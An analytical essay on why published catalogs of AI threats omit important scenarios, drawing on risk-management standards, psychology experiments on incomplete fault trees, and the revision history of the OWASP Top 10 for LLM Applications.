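# Why catalogs of AI threat models leave out the scenarios that end up mattering

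## What a catalog of AI threats is, and what counts as an omission

A catalog of AI threats is a published list of ways in which artificial intelligence could cause harm. Government agencies, AI companies, standards bodies, auditors and academic researchers all publish them. Companies rely partly on these lists to decide which tests to run on a new model, as do funders deciding which research to pay for and legislators deciding which uses to restrict. A harm that is on no list tends to get no tests, funding or rules. Some harms that later turn out to matter are missing from the lists, for reasons that have as much to do with how people make lists as with AI.

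Catalogs of AI threats are built from threat models, which are accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and to whom. For example, a fraudster clones a manager's voice, phones the accounts department and has it pay a false invoice. A scenario is a specific course of events leading to an outcome, so it is more detailed than any category of risk. A taxonomy is a catalog that sorts risks into categories. A risk register is a catalog that an organization keeps for its own use, usually with a rating for each risk and the name of the person responsible for it. Other catalogs are top-ten lists, such as the one that OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, publishes for applications built on language models. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, found AI risk taxonomies with ten, dozens and thousands of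 entries, and little guidance in any of them on which entries apply to a particular use.

### How a risk gets onto a list

Organizations drawing up a register often use *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization known as ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and divides risk assessment into three steps. An organization identifies risks by finding, recognizing and describing them, then analyzes their causes, consequences and likelihood, and then evaluates which of them call for action. Treatment, which is what the organization does about a risk, comes after assessment, so a scenario left out during identification is never analyzed, evaluated or treated.

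The objectives in this definition are the organization's own, so a harm to outsiders enters the register only if the organization counts their safety among its aims. Product safety standards instead define risk by harm to people. A bank's register and a regulator's taxonomy can therefore differ on the same AI system even if both were compiled carefully, so judging a catalog fairly requires checking its stated scope first.

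ISO lists things to consider when identifying risks, including signs of emerging risks, the limits of available knowledge, and the biases and assumptions of the people involved, but it leaves the choice of method open. In a hazard and operability study, a method that began in the chemical industry, a team goes through a system part by part and asks what would happen if there were more of something than the designers intended, less of it, or none. In the fishbone method, the team works backwards from a bad outcome, repeatedly asking how it might come about, under headings such as people, equipment and methods. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, point out that a team using the fishbone method that misses an important heading also misses every cause that belonged under it.

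General-purpose AI strains such methods, which engineers developed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behavior. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, went through each stage of the standard process and collected the problems that nobody has solved for the most capable general-purpose models. They sorted these by cause: experts lack a consensus, or AI clashes with established risk management, or people agree on what to do and have not done it. Two of their entries bear directly on omissions. How to identify events with no historical precedent falls under the clash with established practice, since much of that practice relies on past cases. How to take account of foreseeable misuse falls under plain failure to implement, and they observe that most organizations do not systematically list misuse scenarios at all. So some gaps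 persist because no one knows how to close them, and others because no one has sat down to do it. (The paper deliberately proposes no solutions.)

### Four ways a list can fail

Imagine a hospital that wrote its AI risk register in January and lets an AI agent book its scans. For six weeks that autumn, its agent and the insurer's agent are stuck in a loop, each offering the other later and later dates, and a patient learns two months late that she has cancer.

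Perhaps nobody had thought of the scenario. The people at the January workshop discussed wrong answers, leaked records and power cuts, but not the insurer's software.

Perhaps somebody had suggested the scenario, and the group cut it. A contracts manager wrote "our agent and the insurer's delay care between them" on a card. Hers was the sixteenth card, and the group left it out because the form had only fifteen rows.

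Or the register had a row that covered the event only in the loosest sense: "AI system causes harm to patients. Owner: medical director. Action: monitor." After the event the medical director can point to this row. In January it gave her nothing to look for. (A catch-all entry, the "all other problems" line at the bottom of many lists, is the extreme case.)

Or the register described the loop exactly, but the hospital rated its likelihood one out of five, ranked it fourteenth of fifteen and spent nothing on it.

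The patient's diagnosis is equally late in all four versions, but the remedies are different. Where nobody thought of the scenario, inviting someone who deals with insurers might have brought it up. That would not have helped the contracts manager, who was already in the room and needed a longer form. The medical director needed someone to rewrite her row, and the hospital that ranked the loop fourteenth needed better judgment about likelihood or a bigger budget.

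The word "omission" should therefore mean only a scenario that no entry in a dated edition of a catalog describes closely enough to act on. By this definition, the hospital omitted the loop in the cases where nobody thought of it, where the group cut it, and where only the vague row covered it. In the case where the register described the loop but the hospital gave it little weight, the failure was in the rating and should be counted separately from omissions.

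An outsider who has only the published edition cannot tell whether nobody thought of a missing scenario or an editor cut it. Finding out requires drafts, minutes or earlier editions, which is one reason to keep such records. Ziosi and colleagues want a register to document its scope, assumptions, methods and "versioned changes over time". ISO asks analysts to document the exclusions they make and pass them on to decision makers.

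### How much detail is enough

Whether a catalog has omitted a scenario depends on how closely an entry must describe it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reproduces a set of risk categories that includes "Malicious Use", defined as risks from "humans intentionally using the AI system to cause harm". *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes a taxonomy of catastrophic risks that uses the same phrase for one of its four branches, alongside AI race conditions, organizational risks and rogue AI. The phrase is fine as a heading, but as a prediction it is almost impossible to prove wrong, because voice-clone fraud, a fake video of a candidate, a break-in at a power company and a recipe for nerve gas would all count as successes. The people who had to prepare for these things could not have learned from it whether to retrain bank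 clerks or screen orders for chemicals.

A catalog should be scored on its most detailed entries, since it would be unfair to judge it by its headings alone. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* also gives lower-level examples, such as AI-assisted coups and the efficient design of biochemical weapons, which are much more specific than its headings. A workable test of whether an entry matches an event is to show the entry to the person responsible for the system, without mentioning the event, and ask what she would do differently. If she would give the same answer whatever was about to happen, the entry does not count as a match.

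Even so, what counts as an omission depends on who is reading. "Hallucination", a model's tendency to state false things fluently, is a well-understood entry. Piorkowski and colleagues note that a low rate of false summaries may hardly matter to someone skimming a movie review but may matter a great deal to someone summarizing a legal contract. An entry can therefore describe the model's behavior precisely and still give a law firm no guidance.

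The number of omissions in a catalog depends on how much coverage a scorer requires. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares a taxonomy for auditors with the twelve areas of generative-AI risk listed by NIST, the US standards agency. The taxonomy covers seven areas directly and four partially, and has a gap in one, intellectual property. A lenient scorer would therefore count eleven areas as covered, while a strict one would count seven. The taxonomy's makers could have claimed a match for intellectual property because a subcategory on leaks of confidential information overlaps with part of it. They recorded a gap instead, under a rule they call "named gaps over weak matches", which would be useful to anyone scoring a catalog.

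But splitting a risk into detailed entries can make it look smaller than it is. Many organizations place risks on a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and Koessler and Schuett warn that the rating depends on how finely a risk is described. Finer descriptions produce more risks, each with a lower rating. Suppose a company faces forty independent misuse scenarios, each with a 1 percent chance of happening this year. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. A single entry for "malicious use" would go near the top of the register, but if the forty scenarios are listed separately, each lands in the bottom row, where nobody spends money. An editor who splits entries to make them less vague can therefore cause the other failure, in which a scenario is listed but ignored, unless she also keeps a total for the group.

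### A test by dated edition

With that threshold in place, we can test any catalog by comparing one dated edition with events from after that date, collected by a rule chosen before looking at the entries. The date matters because editors revise catalogs, and this year's edition will rightly include events that came as a surprise last year.

| | The harm occurred after the edition's date | The harm did not occur |
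|---|---|---|
| An entry describes it closely enough to act on | Hit | False alarm |
| No entry does | Miss | Not countable |

The bottom right cell holds everything that nobody listed and that did not happen. That set is endless, so a catalog has no overall accuracy score, only two partial ones. Suppose a catalog has 20 entries, 12 distinct harms follow, and 9 of them each match a different entry. The catalog covered 75 percent of the harms (9 of 12), and 45 percent of its entries came true (9 of 20). Expanding it to 2,000 entries might raise the first figure close to 100 percent while lowering the second below 1 percent. Both figures are needed because coverage alone favors longer lists.

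Researchers have run checks of roughly this kind. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) tested an existing taxonomy of generative-AI risks against 8,356 scenarios that the researchers had generated about AI agents at work, 11 failure cases from a study of agent behavior, and 222 workplace incidents from three public databases. A language model matched the generated scenarios to the closest category, and people matched the failure cases and incidents by hand. The researchers marked whatever had no suitable match, grouped these items by theme, and used the themes to extend the taxonomy to 15 categories and 44 subcategories. This is a sound way to find gaps, but the generated scenarios are limited to what the generator can produce, so the check relies on the incidents to compare the taxonomy with real events.

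Checking a catalog for omissions can also support it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) uses a fixed list of ten categories to classify the AI risks that companies mention in their annual reports. To test whether the list was too narrow, its authors had a language model label 100 such mentions without seeing the categories. The model successfully labeled 96 of them, using 107 different labels, which the authors merged into eight themes. Six themes corresponded directly to existing categories, the other two (data governance and model ethics) were each close to one, and nothing suggested a missing category. This is evidence for the list, but the authors acknowledge that the exercise could not validate four of the ten categories, because they never came up in the sample. Annual reports also include only risks that companies have thought of and chosen to disclose, so the check could not reveal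 a harm that none of these companies had considered.

### Hindsight, chosen cases and false alarms

Hindsight, the tendency to find an event more predictable once one knows that it happened, can distort a count of omissions in both directions. A missing scenario starts to look like negligence because it now seems obvious, while a vague entry can pass for foresight because the reader fills in the details from the news. One partial safeguard is to give the scorers a mix of real and invented events, without saying which are which, and check whether they credit the catalog with predicting the invented ones just as often.

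The choice of cases is a worse problem. A writer who sets out to explain why catalogs fail will think first of famous failures, and a collection of failures has a miss rate of 100 percent by construction. A fair sample would include all events of some kind within some period, whether or not the catalogs listed them. Incident databases, which collect reported cases of AI causing harm, are one possible source. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many of them rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain what attracted public attention rather than what was most probable or most severe. A catalog can score well against such a database merely because its editors followed the same news as the people who filed the reports. Raw counts also ignore the size of each harm, and missing one pandemic matters more than correctly listing a great many nuisances.

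False alarms should be judged the most leniently. Some are harms that just haven't happened yet. A harm with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 90 percent chance of not happening in ten years, and listing it was not a mistake. Other harms don't occur because somebody listed them. The options for treating a risk in ISO's guideline include removing its source and changing its likelihood, and when these work there is no event to count. If the hospital had acted on its row about the two booking agents and limited each to three postponements, the loop would never have formed, and a later scorer would have counted the row as a false alarm. Because of this defense effect, a low count of incidents is, on its own, weak evidence that an entry was not worth including. A miss is firmer evidence, because the event did occur and anyone can check whether the old edition listed it.

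### Why people make lists anyway

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies keep taxonomies of risk, for good reasons. People who try to identify risks without a structure will probably miss some. Managers and researchers need a shared understanding of what counts as a risk before they can deal with it together. Other techniques, such as checklists, need a set of categories to start from. A taxonomy can also reveal its own gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a grid with the technical reasons an AI system might pursue the wrong goals on one axis and the ways this might lead to catastrophe on the other. They could place published scenarios in four of the six cells, and they put a question mark in each of the other two, which both involve several AI systems interacting.

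*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues that AI risk cannot be quantified without a valid and comprehensive taxonomy of scenarios. Its example is model inversion, an attack that recovers private training data from a model. A security engineer sees a privacy breach, while the company faces a fine and a damaged reputation, and a purely technical threat model often leaves out the connection. The argument is persuasive about the need to describe scenarios, since nobody can estimate the probability of one that has not been described. It is harder to establish that a taxonomy is comprehensive. A grid shows gaps only along the axes its makers chose, and, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* notes, a map of what a taxonomy covers cannot reveal a category it lacks, because the missing category never appears as a row. Finding a missing category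 requires comparing the taxonomy with something outside it.

Koessler and Schuett write that a fully comprehensive taxonomy is rarely possible in practice, and that taxonomies will "most likely miss some risks or risk sources". They advise keeping at least two complementary taxonomies and reviewing them regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Ziosi and colleagues, citing them, warn that a taxonomy may convey "a misleading sense of completeness" where empirical data are lacking. An incomplete list does limited damage if everyone who uses it remembers that it is incomplete and looks for what is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that few had committed to looking. On commitments to identify previously unknown risks, nine scored 0 percent and the other three scored no more than 10 percent.

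## Experiments on how people judge an incomplete list of causes

Someone who reads a list of risks can, in principle, allow for what it leaves out. If she suspects that half the likely causes are missing, she can put half her worry on the catch-all entry, "all other problems". Since the 1970s psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly with everyday matters such as cars that won't start. People do allow for missing causes to some extent, but much too little to match the judgments of others who saw the whole list.

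### The car that won't start

The best-known experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to break a failure down into possible causes, and each of those into its own causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew one for a car that fails to start. Six branches covered named problems: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. The seventh was "all other problems". A group of 93 college students saw the whole tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees that were missing three of the named branches. The researchers told all the participants in the instructions that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

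*Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a later account by the same three researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, gives the figures. Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 failures in every 100 under "all other problems", 19.5 under the starting system, 14.4 under ignition and 5.1 under mischief. The group whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have counted those failures under "all other problems", raising its figure to 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8, but the figure rose only to 14.0. The other group's tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, so its figure should have risen to 61.1, but it rose only to 22.7.

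The researchers then tested professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and gave the catch-all 6.0. Sixteen saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. They gave the catch-all 21.5, when they should have given it 44.1.

| Group and missing branches | "All other problems", full tree | Pruned tree, if people had allowed fully for the gap | Pruned tree, if they had ignored the gap | Pruned tree, actual answer |
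|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 9.7 | 21.5 |

The "ignored the gap" column is calculated from the published figures by assuming that people forget the missing branches entirely and scale up the rest to total 100. For the first group of students, that means dividing 7.8 by 0.61, since the three missing branches had held 39 of the 100 points. This gives 12.8, very close to what the students said. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh by this measure. The mechanics went about a third of the way from ignoring the gap to allowing for it fully, while students with the same tree hardly moved. Sixteen mechanics are too few to settle the matter, but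 in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, people who knew more about the field were also less biased and still did not adjust completely.

In a second study by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. This finding is more worrying for anyone who uses a catalog to decide how much to spend on safety, because an incomplete list may lower their estimate of the total danger as well as misdirect their attention within it.

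Fischhoff and colleagues also split a single branch into two. Students gave the two pieces more points in total than others had given the whole branch. Adding detail underneath the branches had only small effects. The splitting result is compatible with Koessler and Schuett's warning that dividing a risk into finer entries makes it look smaller, because the two cases use different forms. The students were dividing 100 points among the rows, so they gave extra points to an extra row. On a risk matrix, a manager compares each row separately with a fixed threshold, and each piece falls short of it. An editor could therefore make the same risk look larger or smaller by choosing which form to use.

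### Availability

Researchers first explained these results by availability, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People readily think of ignition trouble when the word "ignition" is on the page. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, demonstrated the habit by asking people how many different committees could be formed from a group of ten. The median answer was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, because choosing two people to serve is the same as choosing eight to leave out, but pairs are much easier to picture. Tversky and Kahneman also applied the idea to risk, noting that an expedition looks safer than it is if some of its dangers are hard to conceive of or don't come to mind.

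Availability usually works well, since common things tend to be easier to remember, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, had students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judge how often people die of 41 causes. They generally knew which causes were the most and least common, but their errors were systematic. Tornadoes killed about 99 Americans a year and the average estimate was 564, while diabetes killed about 39,000 and the estimate was under 1,500. People also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was more common.

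Newspaper coverage was skewed in a similar way. In a follow-up that Slovic and colleagues describe, researchers counted the deaths reported by a newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, in alternate months of one year. It reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide. In both newspapers the researchers studied, coverage closely matched people's estimates even after controlling for the true death rates (partial correlations of 0.89 and 0.85). Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the newspapers caused the errors, because editors may print what their readers already find important. Either way, availability is a plausible mechanism behind salience, including in expert surveys taken soon after a risk has been in the news.

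People could not avoid these sources of bias even when Lichtenstein and colleagues specifically instructed them to. So a line in a workshop handout telling participants to beware of recent headlines will probably do little.

### Other explanations for the small catch-all

Some explanations other than availability make the students' judgments look more reasonable. One is ambiguity, since a student whose tree has no ignition branch may count an electrical fault in the ignition as a battery problem and so allow for it under another heading. Another is credibility, since readers reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes and that any missing ones are minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested both explanations alongside availability in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied the credibility of a cover story, and they separately observed people generating causes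 of the fault to isolate the effect of availability.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the problem is availability, the list's makers should think of more causes. If it is ambiguity, they should sharpen the definitions so that two readers put the same event in the same row. If it is credibility, and readers trust the list too much, its makers should say plainly what they did not look for. Credibility may matter even more for AI catalogs than for a diagram of car problems, since readers have better reason to trust a list from a standards agency than one from a psychologist's experiment.

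Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that even together, these explanations are not enough. Across five studies, they found that people's probabilities are biased toward equal shares for each event listed on the form. They suggest that people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but top experts in decision analysis, who elicit such probabilities from others professionally, also showed it.

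On this account, a catch-all entry starts with the same share as any other entry, however many causes it covers. That share is one seventh, or about 14 percent, in the full car tree and one quarter in the pruned tree. In a catalog with 20 named entries, it is one twenty-first, or less than 5 percent. Adding ten more entries lowers it to about 3 percent, even if all ten are minor and the serious omissions remain. The same reasoning would explain the result for the split branch, which starts with two shares instead of one.

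### Anchoring

Anchoring means starting from a given figure and adjusting too little away from it. In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. People first said whether the answer was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

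People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students had time for only the first few multiplications before guessing the rest, so those who began with the small numbers started from a lower figure. Their median estimate was 512, against 2,250 for the other group. The true product is 40,320, so both groups adjusted upward, but by far too little.

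A committee revising a catalog usually has an anchor in front of it, namely the previous edition. This is a much better starting point than a wheel of fortune, and throwing it away every year would be wasteful. The experiments do suggest, though, that the committee will change less than its members would think right if they had begun with an empty page. (They measured estimates of quantities, so the extension to the contents of a list is an inference.)

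### Support theory

The result with the split branch has a more general explanation. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can summon for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

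P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The crucial assumption concerns what happens when someone spells out A as two separate parts, A₁ and A₂. The support for the parts, added together, is at least as great as the support for A described as a whole:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one experiment, people estimated that 58 percent of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other people separately estimated 22 percent for heart attacks, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes, which adds up to 73 percent.

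The theory predicts that people will give a catalog's catch-all entry too little weight because nobody has spelled it out. Suppose that in the mind of the manager at the hospital with the AI booking agent, the named rows of the register have a combined support of 9 and "all other problems" has a support of 1. She gives the catch-all 1/10, or 10 percent. A colleague then replaces it with "the insurer's software", "an outage at a supplier" and "anything else", each of which has a support of 1. The three together now get 3/12, or 25 percent, although the hospital is no more dangerous than before and the manager has received no new facts about it.

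The theory does not imply that the higher figure is correct, and a vivid description can make a remote danger seem likely. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the scientists who first raised the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Scarier scenarios received more publicity, and the scientists soon regretted raising the subject. Readers may therefore give too much weight to a catalog's detailed entries and too little to what it omits.

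In the fault-tree experiment, the 46.8 that the catch-all "should" have reached came from other students who had seen the starting, ignition and mischief branches in print. By Tversky and Koehler's reasoning, seeing those branches would itself have raised the students' estimates. Nobody compared either group's answers with garage records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers are inconsistent, but it is weaker evidence about how far the catch-all was from the truth.

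Support theory predicts that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to 100 percent. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* mentions reports that they sometimes don't, but notes that these findings have not yet proved robust. Asking for frequencies ("how many in every 100?") instead of probabilities is only a partial remedy. Tversky and Koehler found that it weakens the effect of spelling out the possibilities, but the car experiment already asked for frequencies.

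### From car trouble to catalogs of AI threats

The people in these experiments judged a list they had received from somebody else. Most users of AI catalogs do the same, such as a bank that adopts a published taxonomy or a legislator who reads a summary of one. The experiments are therefore fairly direct evidence about those users. They suggest that printing "this list is not exhaustive" at the top will not be enough, since the car experiment's instructions included a similar sentence.

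Unlike the students, people who write catalogs have to produce the entries themselves, and they have months rather than minutes to do it. If people undervalue the catch-all partly because the missing causes don't come to mind, having to think of causes may make writers less biased than readers. But what writers list still depends on what comes to mind, and those who start from somebody else's taxonomy are partly in the same position as the students.

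Experts miss things in their own analyses. Slovic and colleagues collected examples, including the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. These examples show that competent engineers can leave out a decisive scenario, but not how often this happens, since Slovic and colleagues picked them because something had gone wrong.

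Expertise probably helps less in judging a list of AI risks than in judging a list of reasons a car won't start. The mechanics had spent years working on cars that would not start, and they learned the cause each time. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents negotiating with one another, and much of what catalogs try to cover has never happened. If knowledge of the field reduces the bias, writers of AI catalogs may be closer to the students than to the mechanics despite their credentials, at least for the newest risks.

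Catalog writers can consult other people, which the mechanics apparently could not, and a colleague from another field may immediately think of the missing branch. This helps more if the colleague has been exposed to different information. The second newspaper in the study of causes of death was in New Bedford, Massachusetts, across the country from Eugene, yet the correlation between the two papers in how many deaths they reported from each cause was 0.97. A reader from each city would have had nearly the same picture of how people die, so consulting both would have added little.

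The probability of a catch-all entry can be estimated from past harms, however, without anyone having to imagine new ones. If 12 harms followed the last edition of a catalog and 3 of them matched no entry, a reasonable first estimate is that about a quarter of the harms after the next edition will also match no entry. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 events, and the proportion could change as the technology does. It is still probably a better guide than the roughly 5 percent a catch-all would get as one of 21 equally weighted rows.

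## The OWASP Top 10 for language model applications, 2023 to 2026

To estimate a catch-all from past harms, somebody has to compare a catalog with a record of what went wrong. OWASP, the software-security nonprofit, did this in 2026 for its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the main security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Volunteers make the list by nominating risks, debating them and voting. The list has had three editions, from 2023, November 2024 (labeled 2025) and August 2026. The project did much of its work on the 2025 edition in public, so outsiders can see which risks people proposed and what happened to each proposal.

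### Why there are ten

The list has ten entries because it followed the format of OWASP's established Top 10 for web applications, not because anyone counted ten serious risks. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter for O'Reilly, the project's founder, Steve Wilson, recalls that in spring 2023 he used ChatGPT to summarize papers and blog posts on language model security. He then gave it a few examples from the web application list and asked it to draft a Top 10 for language models in a similar format.

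Volunteers questioned the limit of ten entries. In its June 2024 newsletter, OWASP reported 34 candidates for the next edition and asked whether the Top 10 should become a Top 20 or even a Top 40. In its November 2024 newsletter, OWASP answered that this is "a top list, not an everything list", and that covering everything would dilute the urgent issues.

### From 34 candidates to ten entries

OWASP (2024) scheduled a volunteer vote on the existing entries for April and a call for new ones for May. The call produced 34 candidates, three of which were proposals to rewrite existing entries. After a vote on the candidates in June, the core team merged some and cut others. In late September, OWASP's planning page *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) listed eight existing entries to keep, one to drop (Insecure Plugin Design), and four to add. The additions were retrieval-augmented generation,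 in which an application looks up documents and passes them to the model; system prompt leakage, in which a user extracts the developer's hidden instructions; backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a secret trigger during training; and insecure design.

The final ballot in October had 12 candidates, according to OWASP's October 2024 newsletter, and each voter could choose ten. The candidates were probably the eight existing entries and the four newcomers, which add up to 12. All eight existing entries won places, as did system prompt leakage and retrieval-augmented generation, the latter under the name Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. The other two newcomers, Backdoor Attacks and Insecure Design, did not, although OWASP had described Backdoor Attacks as a key new entry in the same newsletter when it invited people to vote.

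Backdoors remained in the document. As Abbasi (2024) notes in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, the project expanded Training Data Poisoning into Data and Model Poisoning, where a planted trigger fits naturally. Many of the other candidates also clearly fit under a broader entry. For example, Dangerous Hallucinations belongs under Misinformation, and two proposals about exhausting a system's resources belong under Unbounded Consumption.

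Five candidates with no place in the list concerned people using AI to attack others, through methods such as deepfakes, voice cloning and automated social engineering. A bank that used the Top 10 as its only catalog would find nothing about attackers phoning its accounts department with a cloned voice. The omission is reasonable because the list covers weaknesses in applications, and OWASP published a separate guide to deepfakes that September. Alignment and Value Mismatch, a candidate that covered toxic and biased answers, also failed to get an entry.

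Two candidates concerned agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In its July 2024 newsletter, OWASP listed the rising importance of agents first among the trends in the vote, but also noted the overlap with an existing entry, Excessive Agency. The project expanded that entry (OWASP, 2024), which rose from eighth place to sixth. In December 2025, about eighteen months after the nominations, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents. The volunteers had thought of these scenarios early but lacked room for them, much like the group in the hospital example that left out the contracts manager's sixteenth card. Unlike the hospital group, they already had an entry that covered part of the problem.

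### The entries in three editions

The ranks below come from HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, which compares the first two editions, and Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which compares the last two.

| Entry (latest name) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Wider in 2026: attacks through images and audio, and through an agent's memory |
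| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | Same name throughout |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Wider in 2025, to allow for agents |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in 2023 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Training Data Poisoning in 2023 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Model Denial of Service in 2023; now includes runaway costs |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Overreliance in 2023 |
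| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 | New in 2025, as System Prompt Leakage |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | New in 2025 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Insecure Output Handling in 2023 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | – | – | Gone in 2025 |
| Model Theft | 10 | – | – | Gone in 2025; copying a model now falls under Unbounded Consumption |

The 2025 edition dropped two entries from the 2023 list and added two. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories, changed the rank of eight and renamed one. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, calls the latest edition "more evolution than revolution".

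The list deserves credit for including Excessive Agency in 2023, when most applications were chatbots that could do little except reply. The entry was also specific enough to act on. Citadelo's example is a tool for summarizing email that also has permission to send it. A developer who reads this knows to remove the permission, even if it hasn't yet caused anyone harm.

### Anchoring on last year's list

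The project's procedure favored existing entries in several ways. Volunteers voted on them before anyone had formally proposed an alternative. The plan in OWASP's April 2024 newsletter was to re-rank the old entries and then expand the list, which made the old list work like the starting figure in an anchoring experiment. Existing entries also had leads assigned to improve their text. A new entry needed someone to do the same, and it helped if that person had an audience. The lead for retrieval-augmented generation also edited the newsletter, and in the September 2024 issue he asked readers to vote for his entry.

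If the reconstruction above is right, all eight existing entries on the final ballot won places, as did two of the four new candidates. Anchoring would produce this result, but so would a good first list. The core team had already removed the weakest existing entries, and most candidates that duplicated existing entries had been merged into them. In a proper test, a separate group of practitioners would make a list from scratch, with access to the same incidents but not to the previous edition.

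Eric (2026), a blogger, tried a very small version of this in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*. Before consulting the 2026 edition, he wrote down the three risks he considered most important: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information. These are the edition's top three entries. But he was already writing a series on the subject, so he did not really start from a blank page, and few security professionals now could.

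### Adding incidents to the vote

Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the first list had dealt with risks that were still purely theoretical. By 2026 the project had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. OWASP had asked for data once before, in its *Call for Data!* (2024), but Wilson said that 2026 was the first year it had enough data to use in the decision.

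The project gave the vote about 75 percent of the weight and the incidents about 25 percent. Its leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners, but that a wide gap between the two should still be able to move an entry. This seems a sensible precaution for a first attempt, but it limits how much events that surprised the voters can change the list.

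The published order shows that the project did not simply average each entry's place in the vote with its place in the incident record. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have ranked eleventh or lower, so its weighted average would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which the vote and the record agreed, would have scored about 2 and ranked first instead. The project must have combined another kind of score, such as vote totals, which can put the favorite far ahead of the runner-up. Without those scores, outsiders cannot calculate how many incidents it takes to move an entry one place.

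### Incidents that fit no entry

The most useful incidents for finding omissions are those that match nothing on the list. The project left 1,075 records, about 14 percent of the total, unclassified because they lacked detail, so that figure does not show how many incidents fell outside the list. A new kind of harm could well be among them, since people struggle to describe what they have no name for, but many could also be ordinary incidents with short write-ups. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), reports how many incidents were clear enough to classify but fit no category.

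The result for prompt injection implies that some incidents nevertheless fell outside the ten. An entry can drop out of a top ten only if at least ten others rank above it, and the list has only nine other entries. So the project must have sorted the incidents into at least eleven groups, and at least one group with more incidents than prompt injection is missing from the final list. The missing group may be mundane, such as ordinary coding errors in AI products, which OWASP covers elsewhere. But readers would learn more about what the list omits from that group's name and size than from the order of the ten listed entries.

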